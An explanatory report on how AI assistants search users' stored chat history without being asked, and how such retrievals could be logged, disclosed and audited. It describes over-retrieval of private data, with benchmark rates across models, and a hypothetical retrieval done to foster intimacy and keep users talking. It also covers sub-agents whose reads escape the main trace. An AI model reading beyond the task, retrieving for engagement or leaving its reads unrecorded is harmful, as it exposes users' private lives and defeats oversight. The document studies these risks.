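# When an AI assistant consults a user's stored history on its own initiative: logging, disclosure and audit

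## How AI assistants search a user's past conversations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate their answers with a large language model, a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. The model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. In a new chat, it receives only the text that the surrounding software gives it, called its *context*. The context usually begins with the company's standing instructions, the *system prompt*, followed by the user's message. If an assistant seems to remember that a user was renovating a kitchen in March, software has added text about the kitchen to the context.

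*Stored history* is what a company keeps about a user across sessions, outside the model: past chats, saved memories (short notes about the user), summaries, and data from connected accounts such as an email inbox. A *retrieval* adds part of that history to the text the model reads before it answers. Companies increasingly let the model decide when to retrieve and what to fetch. As a result, an assistant asked for a recipe may first read something the user wrote a year earlier about an illness or a marriage.

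### Three routes from the store to the model

Under *preloading*, software inserts stored history into every conversation automatically, so the model doesn't choose to fetch it. The software developer Simon Willison reports in *Claude Memory* (2025) that ChatGPT worked this way at the time, with details of earlier conversations appearing at the start of every new one. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an older Claude memory design that works similarly and is still used in a small number of organisations. In that design, software summarises the user's chats, updates the summary every 24 hours and adds it to each new standalone conversation. Preloading is predictable, but it gives the model the same material whatever the user asks about.

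In a *system-triggered retrieval*, software around the model chooses what to retrieve. For instance, a relevance filter compares the user's message with the stored passages and adds the closest matches to the context. The model reads these passages but has no part in selecting them.

The third route needs a tool, a function outside the model that the software can run at the model's request. The model makes this request with a *tool call*, which has a fixed, machine-readable form. One available tool may be a search of past chats. A *model-initiated retrieval* is one that the model chooses to make without the user having asked for it in that conversation. If the user writes "find our chat about the boiler", the same tool may run, but the user initiated the search. "Chooses" here means only that the model output a tool call when it could have output an answer, and doesn't imply awareness or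 intention.

A single product can use all three routes at once, and the reply seldom shows which one was used. An assistant that suggests a gluten-free lasagne may have had the user's diet in its context from the start, received it from a filter, or searched for it. Anyone who later investigates why the assistant read a particular passage needs to know the route, because preloading follows a rule that applied to everybody, while a model-initiated retrieval results from one decision in one conversation.

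### One retrieval, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant what to cook for six people. In older chats, the user mentioned coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Other chats are about losing a job or getting divorced. The assistant can answer without consulting the old chats, search them for "food restrictions" or "health", or load all the recent chats and read them.

Claude's search tools are the easiest to follow in detail because the model has described them to outsiders. When Willison asked Claude to list its tools in September 2025, the list included two for past chats. One, conversation_search, was described as "Search through past user conversations to find relevant context and information", and the other, recent_chats, fetched conversations by date. Anthropic publishes its system prompts but leaves out the tool descriptions, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Changes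 in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. The fuller instructions are available only in transcriptions that third parties have extracted and posted, such as Adversa AI's *Claude 4.5 original system prompt* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed these transcriptions, and a model can make mistakes when reciting its instructions. However, the copies in circulation agree closely with one another, though they may share an origin, and the tool names match those Willison obtained.

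Before the user types anything, software places the tool descriptions in the context, including each tool's name, purpose and parameters. In the transcribed prompt, these descriptions come before a long passage on when to use the tools. Claude is to watch for phrases that assume a shared past, such as "we decided", or "my project" and "the bug" when no project or bug has come up yet.

When the user's message arrives, the model starts to produce text. If that text is a tool call, the software runs the tool before returning an answer.

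The model also writes the query, and its wording has a large effect on what the search finds. The transcribed guidance recommends nouns likely to have appeared in the original conversation and warns against general verbs and time words. For the dinner, the best noun would be "coeliac", but the model has no reason to think of that word before finding it, so it has to guess at a wider term. "Food restrictions" is a fairly narrow guess, while "health" would match the coeliac disease but might equally match a chat about sleeping badly after the divorce. The recent_chats tool doesn't take a topic. It accepts a number from 1 to 20, a sort order and optional dates, and the guidance allows about five calls in a row, or roughly a hundred conversations.

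Software outside the model carries out the search. Anthropic calls the method retrieval-augmented generation, the general term for looking up passages and adding them to a model's context before it writes. From an ordinary chat, Claude can search all chats outside projects, which are separate workspaces within the account. From inside a project, it can search only that project's conversations. Anthropic does not disclose how the search ranks passages or how much of a chat it returns with each match.

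According to the transcribed account, the search returns a set of excerpts, each with a link to its chat and the date of the last update. The model reads all of them, including anything else the user was discussing at the time. In an example from the transcribed prompt, a user asks where they left off with some quarterly projections, and the search returns an excerpt that covers both the projections and a baby shower. Claude is supposed to leave the baby shower out of its reply, but this limits only what Claude mentions, since the whole excerpt is already in its context.

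Finally, the model answers, or searches again with different terms if the results were poor. If the search succeeds, the user gets a gluten-free menu, and the reply may or may not explain why it leaves out gluten.

### Terms for describing a retrieval

The *trace* is the ordered record of the model's tool calls, their results and its answer, plus its written reasoning if the company keeps it. An *access log* is a record of retrievals that the system writes, independently of what the model says it did. A *self-report* is the model's own account of what it consulted or why. In the dinner example, the model gives a self-report if the user asks why there is no pasta on the menu and it replies that it remembered an old chat about bread. A *source display* is the part of the interface that shows a user which stored items the assistant used in an answer.

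The *minimum scope* is the smallest set of stored data needed to do the task properly. For the dinner, knowing that the user cannot eat gluten seems to be enough. *Over-retrieval* means fetching personal data outside the minimum scope. The model would do this if it loaded all the recent chats, which include details of the divorce. The boundary is debatable even here, because someone who has just lost a job might want a cheap menu, which would put the job loss within scope. The model can also retrieve less than the minimum scope. If it answers directly, without reading any private data, it may suggest wheat pasta to someone with coeliac disease.

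*Strategic retrieval* is a choice about whether to search, or what to search for, that is explained by an aim other than the user's task. For example, a model would be retrieving strategically if it looked up the user's divorce because an intimate tone tends to keep people talking. If it looked up the divorce because of a clumsy query, it would only be over-retrieving, though the two traces could look much alike.

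### Who decides in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Claude has separate systems for searching past chats and for memory. It now saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, and the user can read, edit and delete them in the settings. In 2026, Anthropic moved most users to this design from the older daily summary and gave them until 9 September to export the old summary's contents.

Memory and search treat sensitive matters differently, which matters for the dinner. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity to memory, and it never saves a few things, such as immigration status and criminal history. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) quotes a transcription of the prompt for Fable 5.1, a Claude model current in September 2026, that also lists financial hardship as sensitive. Under the default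 settings, then, neither the coeliac disease nor any money trouble after the job loss should be in memory. Both are still in the old chats, which the search tool covers. The exceptions Anthropic lists are incognito chats, which never enter the history, and chats in which Claude has used the person's linked financial accounts. Claude could therefore learn of the coeliac disease only by searching, and the same search can turn up the divorce. The model's decision to search matters more because memory filters out the most private material and search does not.

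The model decides whether to search past conversations and runs the search through a tool call. It is less clear how saved topics reach the model. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions a changed deadline and "your next conversation already knows", which sounds like preloading. The company does not say whether every topic enters every context or only selected ones do.

OpenAI's description of ChatGPT is even harder to sort into the three routes. *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. It says ChatGPT does not search the history for every response, but looks for relevant context "when it is likely to improve a response". ChatGPT is the name of the whole product, so the model might make that judgement, in which case these are model-initiated retrievals, or a filter might make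 it before the model receives any input. OpenAI does not say which. The selective wording also does not prove that preloading has ended since Willison described it, because OpenAI keeps a continually updated summary of the user and does not explain how the summary reaches the model.

According to the OpenAI page, memory can also shape web searches. The company's example is that a location or dietary preference may help refine a search for restaurants. A stored fact can therefore become part of a query sent to the web, as well as influence the assistant's reply.

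Google has been the most explicit about the model's role. Personal Intelligence, a Gemini app feature released in beta in January 2026, draws on products such as Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip. Without being asked to search, the model "agentically and securely executes searches" for the trip in recent emails and for past restaurant reservations, to learn what the user likes. It searches partly because there is too much data to fit in its context. Gemini 3, the model behind the feature at launch, could hold a million tokens (words or parts of words), and a person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", which selects pieces of the data, condenses them and adds the result to the model's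 context.

Even here, the model may not decide alone. Venkatachary also wrote that "the system" separates general questions, which get a quick unpersonalised reply, from complex personal ones. That looks like a system-triggered gate followed by model-initiated searches, but Google does not disclose whether the gate is a separate program or the model's own first judgement. Google also does not say what the packing leaves out, or where the line falls between general and personal questions. For example, "What should I cook for six people" could be either.

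Google also says that Gemini is meant to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss the data if the user asks. This rule is awkward for a person with coeliac disease, who needs a menu without gluten. An assistant that silently avoids gluten because of a diagnosis in an old email is arguably making just such an assumption. Venkatachary listed missed life changes among the feature's known faults, and gave the example of Gemini proposing an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. The divorce in the dinner case can therefore be relevant, since an assistant that doesn't know about it can make this kind of mistake, but reading about a divorce to plan a meal probably goes too far.

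All three companies let users switch the features off, though the starting positions differ.

| Assistant | What the user can switch | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Search of past chats; memory; sensitive topics in memory; memory for a single chat; incognito chats | Search on for paid plans once available; memory on for individual plans; sensitive topics off |
| ChatGPT | Memory as a whole; in some versions saved memories and chat history separately; temporary chats with or without personalisation | OpenAI states no general default; its improved memory starts off in healthcare and regulated workspaces |
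| Gemini (January 2026) | Each connected service, such as Google Workspace, Photos, YouTube or Search | Off |

Memory settings do not always cover what their names suggest. Turning memory off for one chat in Claude also stops Claude from searching old chats during that chat, but the chat stays in the history, where later searches can find it. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete any memory topics that came from it. In ChatGPT, turning off saved memories also turns off the use of chat history, but ChatGPT still makes limited use of past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the user has chosen.

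These switches only control whether the assistant may search a user's past conversations. The model or the software around it determines when to run each search and what to look for.

### From searching on request to searching on judgement

When Anthropic introduced chat search in August 2025, coverage described it as a feature users would trigger themselves. In *Anthropic’s Claude chatbot can now remember your past conversations*, Hayden Field wrote for The Verge that Claude would recall old chats only if asked, and described a company video in which a user asks what they had been discussing before a vacation. A month later, Willison relayed the same finding from Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers such systems. Khemani found that Claude began each conversation with a blank slate and used its memory only when the user explicitly invoked it.

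Claude's design already allowed it to search past conversations without a request from the user. Willison contrasted ChatGPT's preloading with systems in which the model decides when to use memory through tools, and Claude's was of the second kind. Even when a user asks for a search, the model has to recognise the request. How far it goes beyond such requests depends on its training and the instructions in its context, and a company can change either without adding a new feature.

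In the transcribed Claude 4.5 prompt the instructions go well beyond requests. They start from the observation that people refer to earlier conversations without saying so outright, and warn that a missed cue, in the wording of Adversa AI's copy, "breaks continuity and forces users to repeat themselves". That still ties a search to something in the user's message. Another line does not: Claude is to use the tools also "when context from previous discussions would improve the response". Nor is it to check first. If Claude wants to call one of the tools, the transcribed text reads, "just call it, do not ask the user first". (Whether a setting that someone left on months ago amounts to permission is a separate dispute.)

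Anthropic's published text also favors using tools before asking the user. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, has a new section on acting and clarifying, which Willison reproduced. When a request leaves out minor details, Claude should make a reasonable attempt instead of interviewing the person. If a tool could supply the missing information, for example by searching, looking up a location or checking a calendar, Claude should call it before asking. Under another new passage, Claude should look for a suitable tool before concluding that it has no access to past conversations, among other things. The published prompt is firmer evidence than a leaked one, but these passages concern tools in general and set no condition for searching a user's history.

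Less is publicly documented for later models. Anthropic's documentation shows that the published prompt for Fable 5.1 lists past-chat search among the features a user can turn on and off. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked the model where some of its other instructions came from. The model's output described further blocks after the published text, including notes on the memory system and the past-chats tools. This is a self-report, and the wording of those blocks is not public. Breunig noticed a related change in the transcribed prompt for the same model. An older passage on search prescribed one tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. The newer passage reads "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." It probably governs web searches, since the older passage's examples were about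 video games and research news, but it moves the same kind of decision, how much to search, from a written rule to the model.

Anthropic's help page still describes chat search as something the user prompts, with sample requests such as "Let's continue where we left off with [project]." Someone who had read only that page would not expect a question about dinner to start a search. OpenAI's page and Google's paper both state that the assistant looks for personal context when it judges the context useful. None of the three gives a figure for how often the assistant searches without a request. According to Willison, Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes its chat prompts, so the instructions behind this judgement are even harder to inspect for ChatGPT and Gemini.

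The dinner question shows how much those instructions can leave to the model. The transcribed Claude prompt lists cases in which Claude should not search past chats, including a new topic that comes with complete context. A separate rule of thumb says Claude should not use the tools when the message makes no reference to the past. "What should I cook for six people?" makes no such reference and looks complete, so under these rules Claude should simply answer. Yet the reply would be better if it took the coeliac disease into account. The other part of the same prompt makes that a reason to search, but Claude cannot determine whether a search would help until it has run one.

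## Whether a retrieval is an action that needs oversight

When an assistant searches old chats before suggesting a menu, it sends no message and changes no file, but it may read about a divorce. The case for treating that as an action someone should be able to check rests on four premises:

1. The model selects among alternatives: whether to search, and for what.
2. The selection has effects on the answer, on what can leak later, and on what users can expect of the assistant.
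3. The user did not authorise this particular selection.
4. Selections of this kind, when an agent makes them, should be open to review.

An *agent* is a model that works through a task by making tool calls and reading the results. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the one about authorisation fails as worded.

### Selecting what to read

Researchers who build agent memory already treat retrieval as an action in a technical sense, meaning a move the model can make at each step. *Agentic Memory* (2026) describes AgeMem, a system that gives the model six memory tools. One of them, RETRIEVE, adds the stored items closest in meaning to a query to the context. This makes memory control an "intrinsic component of decision-making" instead of a set of fixed rules outside the model. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the developers trained these choices by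 reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that score well. One stage rewarded success at the task, which alone gives the model no reason to retrieve less.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that anyone who sets limits beforehand must do so without knowing which documents the model will access, because the model decides when to query and what to query for.

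A sceptic could argue that retrieval is ordinary computation. A language model constantly gives some earlier words in its context more weight than others, and nobody asks for a log of that. On this view, fetching a chat from last March is the same operation applied to older text.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing how agents are built, distinguishes reasoning, which works on text the model already has in view, from retrieval, which reads from a long-term store. The framework calls both actions, so that label does little to settle whether retrieval needs oversight. The boundary between store and context matters more, because an old chat about a user's divorce, for example, cannot influence the reply until a retrieval brings it into the context. A model-initiated retrieval also passes through a tool call, which ordinary software can refuse, narrow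 or record, while the model's reasoning offers no such convenient point for intervention.

That answer depends on how companies build their products. If a context window could hold a person's whole history, the model might select from it internally, without a tool call. The premise also fails when something other than the model selects what to retrieve. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), a controller outside the language model learns which of six memory operations to run. This is a system-triggered retrieval, even though the trigger is learned, and a reviewer would have to examine the controller.

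### What reading changes

Reading a user's old chats seems to change nothing in the world. Even a mistaken search leaves the chats as they were, unlike a mistaken payment, which costs money. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classifies retrieval as an internal action, separate from external actions such as controlling a robot or talking to a person.

The answer does change, though. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) give an example very close to the coeliac dinner, in which a system retrieves an old note about a gluten allergy that the request didn't mention. In their example of how this can go wrong, a user asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly notes that the user is no longer allergic, which affects later recommendations.

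Retrieved information can also leave the conversation. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who is entitled under national law not to declare the illness to insurers. The survivor has switched on a chatbot's memory and talks to it about the fear of the cancer returning. Later, the survivor asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire, and it drafts the answers using what it has stored. The answers leave out the cancer but mention routine check-ups at a hospital and describe a career break as "health-related". The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the applicant as a higher risk.

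KC and colleagues call this a compositional harm. Each step is lawful on its own and necessary for the harm, but together the steps break the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information. Someone who checked only the finished questionnaire would find nothing wrong. The case is invented and does not show how often such chains occur, but it shows how a harmless-looking answer can depend on an earlier retrieval.

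It is harder to say what users can expect. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* of "invisible processing", in which people do not know that an organisation is using their information and so cannot exercise their rights over it. This can happen even when the retrieval doesn't change the assistant's answer. If the assistant opens a chat about a user's divorce to answer a question about dinner, a user who doesn't know has no chance to object, and one who finds out may tell the assistant less in future.

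Data protection law also treats reading data as an action. The UK text of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines "processing" to include "retrieval, consultation, use". A search of old chats therefore falls within the law, though the definition leaves open how closely anyone must watch each search.

### Whether a setting left on is consent

The hardest objection to answer is that the user could have turned the search off and did not. It is hard to answer because delegation always works by general permission. A person who gives an accountant access to their files does not approve each folder the accountant opens. If every selection needed separate authorisation, there would be little point in delegating. The third premise is therefore too strong. A defensible version is that a general permission does not settle whether a particular retrieval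 falls within it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists ways an agent can misuse valid authority. The authority may be too broad, the context may get lost over several steps, or a later component may use the authority for a purpose nobody approved. Delegation to agents is also often implicit.

Chat search in Claude has the first of these weaknesses because one switch, on by default, covers every later search. A person who left it on after reading Anthropic's sample requests has allowed Claude to answer "What did we decide about the boiler?" It is hard to read the same switch as permission to search their chats for an illness when they ask about dinner. Whether memory starts on can also depend on when a person's employer signed up. In most organisations created since 31 October 2026, Claude's memory is on by default for each member, though members can turn it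 off.

People may also not know what there is to retrieve. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created silently and without the user's authorisation. The audit covered saved memories, and people presumably have a better idea of what is in their own chats.

One remedy is to make permissions more detailed. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that users should be able to specify which resources an agent may use. They find plain-language instructions inadequate for this and propose converting them into structured permissions that software can enforce and people can audit. This would work well for a rule such as "never search my email", but less well for the dinner, because the user would have to foresee that an old chat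 about bread might matter to a menu.

According to ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions*, the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It seems doubtful that one switch for every future search gives specific consent, or that a switch turned on by default gives unambiguous consent. But consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing, so a company may be able to search lawfully without it.

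American courts have considered the related question of whether lawfully holding someone's messages also permits searching them. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the dispute. Section 702 of a US surveillance law lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and this collection also picks up some Americans' messages. A federal appeals court suggested treating each later query of the stored messages as "a separate Fourth Amendment event that, in itself, must be reasonable" (the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches). In 2025 a district court went further and held that queries about Americans presumptively need a warrant, although the special court that supervises this surveillance had held in 2024 that they do not. The appeals court heard arguments in a second appeal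 on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

The comparison is loose, since an assistant is helping its user and the FBI was investigating a suspect. But it shows that permission to keep data does not necessarily include permission to search it, and that judges disagree about whether it does.

Better notices might not help much. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that notice and consent has a basic flaw, because it assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. The problem is worse with chat search, because when a user leaves the setting on, most of the conversations it will eventually cover have not happened yet.

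### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum had already proposed an alternative that does not depend on a switch. The standard in her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), written about public surveillance, is whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting. At a medical visit, for example, it is fitting to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company (Bit by Bit, *Privacy*).

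*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) sets out the theory as scholars now apply it. They describe a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the norms that govern its transfer. To assess a new technology, they first look for a familiar setting with similar people and information, and ask whether the flow would respect the norms there. A flow that would violate those norms is suspect, but may still be acceptable if it serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting.

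For the dinner, we can reasonably compare the assistant to a personal secretary who knows about the coeliac disease and is arranging a meal. The secretary would be expected to avoid gluten but would have no legitimate reason to reread letters about the divorce. This comparison explains why two passages from the same history can deserve different treatment even though one setting covers both.

Much depends on the choice of comparison, though. A close friend might well remember the divorce and suggest something comforting, while restaurant staff would know neither fact. Diamantis argues that this freedom of choice would favour companies in court, because they have the money and experience to press for the comparison that suits them. The problem may be greater when a company writes its own retrieval instructions, because it then has no opponent.

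Contextual integrity may also not apply. Nissenbaum defines a flow as a movement of information from one party to another. In the dinner case, text moves from a company's store to the same company's model, which uses it to answer the person who wrote it, so arguably there is no flow. KC and colleagues would still count a change of setting as a flow. In their example, a user gives health information while seeking health advice, and the assistant later draws on it for an email to a colleague. They hold that opting in to memory does not permit this. However, the email has an outside recipient, which makes the case much easier to judge. Contextual integrity gives less firm guidance when only the user sees the result. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that scholars disagree over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for agents, which may turn one instruction into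 actions across many services and settings.

### Where oversight should go

Someone could accept that retrievals have effects and still want to reserve limited attention for actions that can do more harm. *PolicyGuide* (2026) takes this approach, using a guide model to check an agent's work against a company's policy. Before any tool call that changes a record, the guide must trace each value to its source and authorise the call. Lookups don't need this authorisation, and the guide's instructions are to use a read tool for any fact the tool can supply before asking the user.

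It is sensible to let an assistant retrieve an order number without oversight. A diagnosis is different because exposing it is itself the harm, and hospitals and banks log who reads a record for that reason. Checks on the final action can also miss what led to it. Ding and colleagues found that existing controls on agents' authority mostly apply when the agent acts, and hardly ever cover the memory that prompted the action. Of the 435 works in their count, 269 dealt with retrieval and 88 with audit. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) notes that an agent can read beyond its task through its own tool calls with no attacker involved, so defences against intruders do not help either.

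Oversight also has drawbacks. An employee who checks whether the model should have read about the divorce has to read about it too. The ICO doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests they may come to rely on other agents to do it. Even a complete trace may not show a reviewer why an agent chose a particular memory action, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* acknowledges is hard to explain.

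These drawbacks are a strong reason not to have people inspect every search, but a much weaker reason not to keep retrievals open to review. Software can easily record each retrieval, and people can then look at a sample or the cases users complain about. Asking the user's permission first makes sense for a narrow group of retrievals, such as those likely to put a diagnosis into a message to someone else.

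### Four meanings of "unmonitored"

"Unmonitored" retrievals may be ones that no system records, that the user is not shown, that nobody reviews, or that someone reviews too late to matter. In practice, some of these can be true while others are not.

| Arrangement | Recorded? | Shown to the user? | Reviewed? | In time to change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat displays each search, but the user scrolls past | Yes | Yes | No | No |
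| The company logs searches and checks a sample each month | Yes | No | Some | No |
| A filter blocks searches for health terms and keeps no log | No | No | Yes, by software | Yes |
| The assistant asks before each search and saves the user's reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the user | Yes |

Anthropic says that Claude's chat searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, with citations linking to the original chats. This makes the searches visible to the user but doesn't show whether anyone at the company checks them. On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic's audit log records when an owner switches memory on or off for the organisation, but not when a member edits an individual memory. An administrator could therefore say accurately that memory is logged but be unable to find out how a particular entry changed.

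How soon a retrieval must be reviewed depends on what the assistant does with the information. If it suggests wheat pasta, the user can correct it before buying any. If it puts a diagnosis into an email, only a review before sending protects the user, although a later review could still lead the company to change the assistant's instructions for other users.

### Cases at the edge

When software preloads memory into a conversation, the model chooses only whether to use it. An access log would contain much the same entry for every conversation and would not show what the model chose. Ding and colleagues describe a "silent integration failure", in which an agent lets sensitive or irrelevant memories affect its behaviour although nothing in the request calls for them. A reviewer therefore has to examine the model's answer, and separately ask the company why its rule loads that material for everyone.

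A decision not to search can do as much harm as a search, for example when an assistant suggests wheat pasta to someone with coeliac disease because it didn't check their history. *Memory as a Controlled Process* includes doing nothing among its six operations, so declining to retrieve is an explicit choice there. In an ordinary assistant, that decision leaves no tool call, and every conversation without a search would count as a decision not to search. Reviewers therefore need some sign that a search was due, such as an instruction the model ignored.

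*Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models in public-service scenarios without chat history and found some evidence that agents neglect records. It summarises the pattern as "Under discretion, agents read without acting; under instruction, they act without reading." The main risks were omitted work and documents that contradicted the records, and agents rarely tried to probe beyond their boundaries. However, the measure of reading covers only two files and doesn't show whether a model read them before it acted.

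A log limited to successful searches would leave out some of the most interesting cases. A search that finds nothing is mostly harmless as far as leaks are concerned, and the district court in the surveillance case viewed queries that returned no Section 702 data as harmless. But an empty result can still affect the model's answer. If the model searches for "food restrictions" and the old chat contains only the word "coeliac", it may answer as if the user can eat anything. The query itself can also be revealing, so a search for "divorce" prompted by a question about dinner should be explained whether or not it finds a chat.

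Sub-agents, which do part of the work for another agent, make it harder to tell which agent read what. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) pairs a main agent with a memory agent that runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals. The memory agent decides whether to insert remembered material into the main agent's next call. That material comes from earlier in the same long task, but a company could arrange access to a user's old chats in the same way. The main agent could then accurately report that it had made no search. If the memory agent read about the user's divorce and passed nothing on, the main agent's trace would contain no sign of it, so any record has to cover the memory agent as well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also requires each hand-over to narrow the authority, so that a sub-agent sent to find food restrictions could not browse the rest of the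 history.

In the last case, the user has turned memory off, but ChatGPT's safety exception still allows limited use of past context. OpenAI applies a similar exception to temporary chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that this use relies on "safety summaries" written by a model trained for safety reasoning. These are short factual notes about earlier conversations that suggested a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It does not disclose whether the chat model, a filter or something else judges their relevance, so it is unclear whether these uses count as model-initiated retrievals.

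The exception makes sense because a question about doses of a medicine may look harmless unless the assistant knows what the person wrote the day before, and someone in danger may have switched memory off. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

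The summaries can be wrong, however. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary is mistaken, the assistant might treat the user with unexplained caution in a chat the user believed had started without any history. OpenAI describes no way for users to see or correct the summaries, and it warns that the sources displayed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. The exception may also grow, since OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Consent cannot justify a retrieval the user has tried to switch off, so it has to be justified by the harm it prevents. Someone other than the user would have to check whether it does prevent harm and how often the summaries are wrong.

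## When an assistant retrieves more than the task needs

Reviewers need a standard for how much the model should have read, and the minimum scope is that standard. Fetching personal data beyond it is over-retrieval. The limit of the scope depends on what counts as doing the task properly.

*PrivacyPeek*, published in June 2026, settles this with a removal test. A piece of information falls outside the minimum scope if an agent could still complete the task correctly without it, even if it would be useful as background or confirmation. In the dinner example, the test puts the information about gluten inside the scope and the divorce outside. The job loss, which was debatable, also falls outside because an expensive menu would still be correct, though the user might have preferred a cheaper one.

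The removal test tends to exclude data used for personalisation. In Google's example of finding restaurants near a hotel, Venkatachary lists past dining history, saved places and YouTube history among the data Gemini may draw on. Only the hotel booking clearly passes the test. But a user who turned the feature on to get recommendations that suit their taste could reasonably argue that their taste is part of the task. A reviewer therefore has to define the task before deciding which data is in scope.

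A task can also have several minimum scopes. The assistant could learn about the gluten from a chat about bread or from one about a hospital appointment. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined a similar problem and found no unique smallest set of permissions for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's email, calendar and file services. For Google's services the figure was 3.2%. The competing sets always allowed different operations, so neither was a smaller version of the other. The same can happen with chats if the one about bread also covers a family quarrel and the one about the hospital also covers other test results. *PrivacyPeek* deals with this by accepting any of several approved routes.

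### Data minimisation in the GDPR

The legal basis for limiting retrieval is the data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. Since the GDPR counts retrieval as processing, the principle applies to a search of old chats even when the company holds those chats lawfully. Because the data must also be adequate, the law does not simply favour reading as little as possible.

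Whether an assistant has retrieved more than it needs depends largely on how the company words its purpose. Almost any old chat is arguably necessary for "personalising replies", but very few are necessary for "suggesting a dinner for six". *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) observes that companies tend to choose broad purposes, and argues that agents make it possible to tie data minimisation to the task the user authorised instead. It adds that this is difficult because a request in ordinary language does not specify which data it requires, unneeded information can enter the agent's reasoning, and someone has to set the agent's access before its exact needs are known.

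### How often agents over-retrieve

*PrivacyPeek* gives agents routine office tasks in 16 fields, such as healthcare and finance, and checks what they read along the way. Its 1,182 cases all use synthetic records. In each case, the agent has the same eight tools, including ones that query a database, read a document and list files, and it can take up to six steps. Every case can be completed within a minimum scope that the researchers fixed before running any model. There is no attacker, meaning that the user is honest and nobody has tampered with the tools or planted instructions in the data, so any reading beyond the minimum scope results from the agent's own tool calls.

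The cases cover seven kinds of over-retrieval.

| Behaviour | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an unrelated file with an ordinary name | While checking a patient's glucose, the agent opens a staff roster and learns of a doctor's back injury | 217 |
| Opening an unrelated file with a sensitive name | It opens a file of passwords during the same kind of task | 158 |
| Opening another format of the requested file | It opens a spreadsheet as well as the loan report, and finds an undisclosed offshore fund | 145 |
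| Reading outside the time window | It loads a patient's full history when asked for today's vital signs | 138 |
| Requesting excess fields | It requests a whole record to obtain two laboratory values | 218 |
| Opening a source marked confidential | It reads a judge's private notes when asked to review a case file | 163 |
| Gathering evidence for a sensitive inference | It reads a customer's purchases, which suggest a pregnancy, when asked for a loyalty balance | 143 |

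The main measure is the *content exposure rate*, the share of cases in which at least one tool result contained a listed item from outside the minimum scope. Because an agent that refused every task would score zero, the researchers also calculate the rate among completed tasks only.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exposure, all cases | Exposure, completed cases | Exposure with a privacy instruction, all cases |
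|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | 7.61% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 13.29% | 6.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 17.21% | 9.98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | 19.36% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 22.51% | 11.77% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.95% | 21.07% | 23.07% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | 30.81% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 30.50% | 16.75% |
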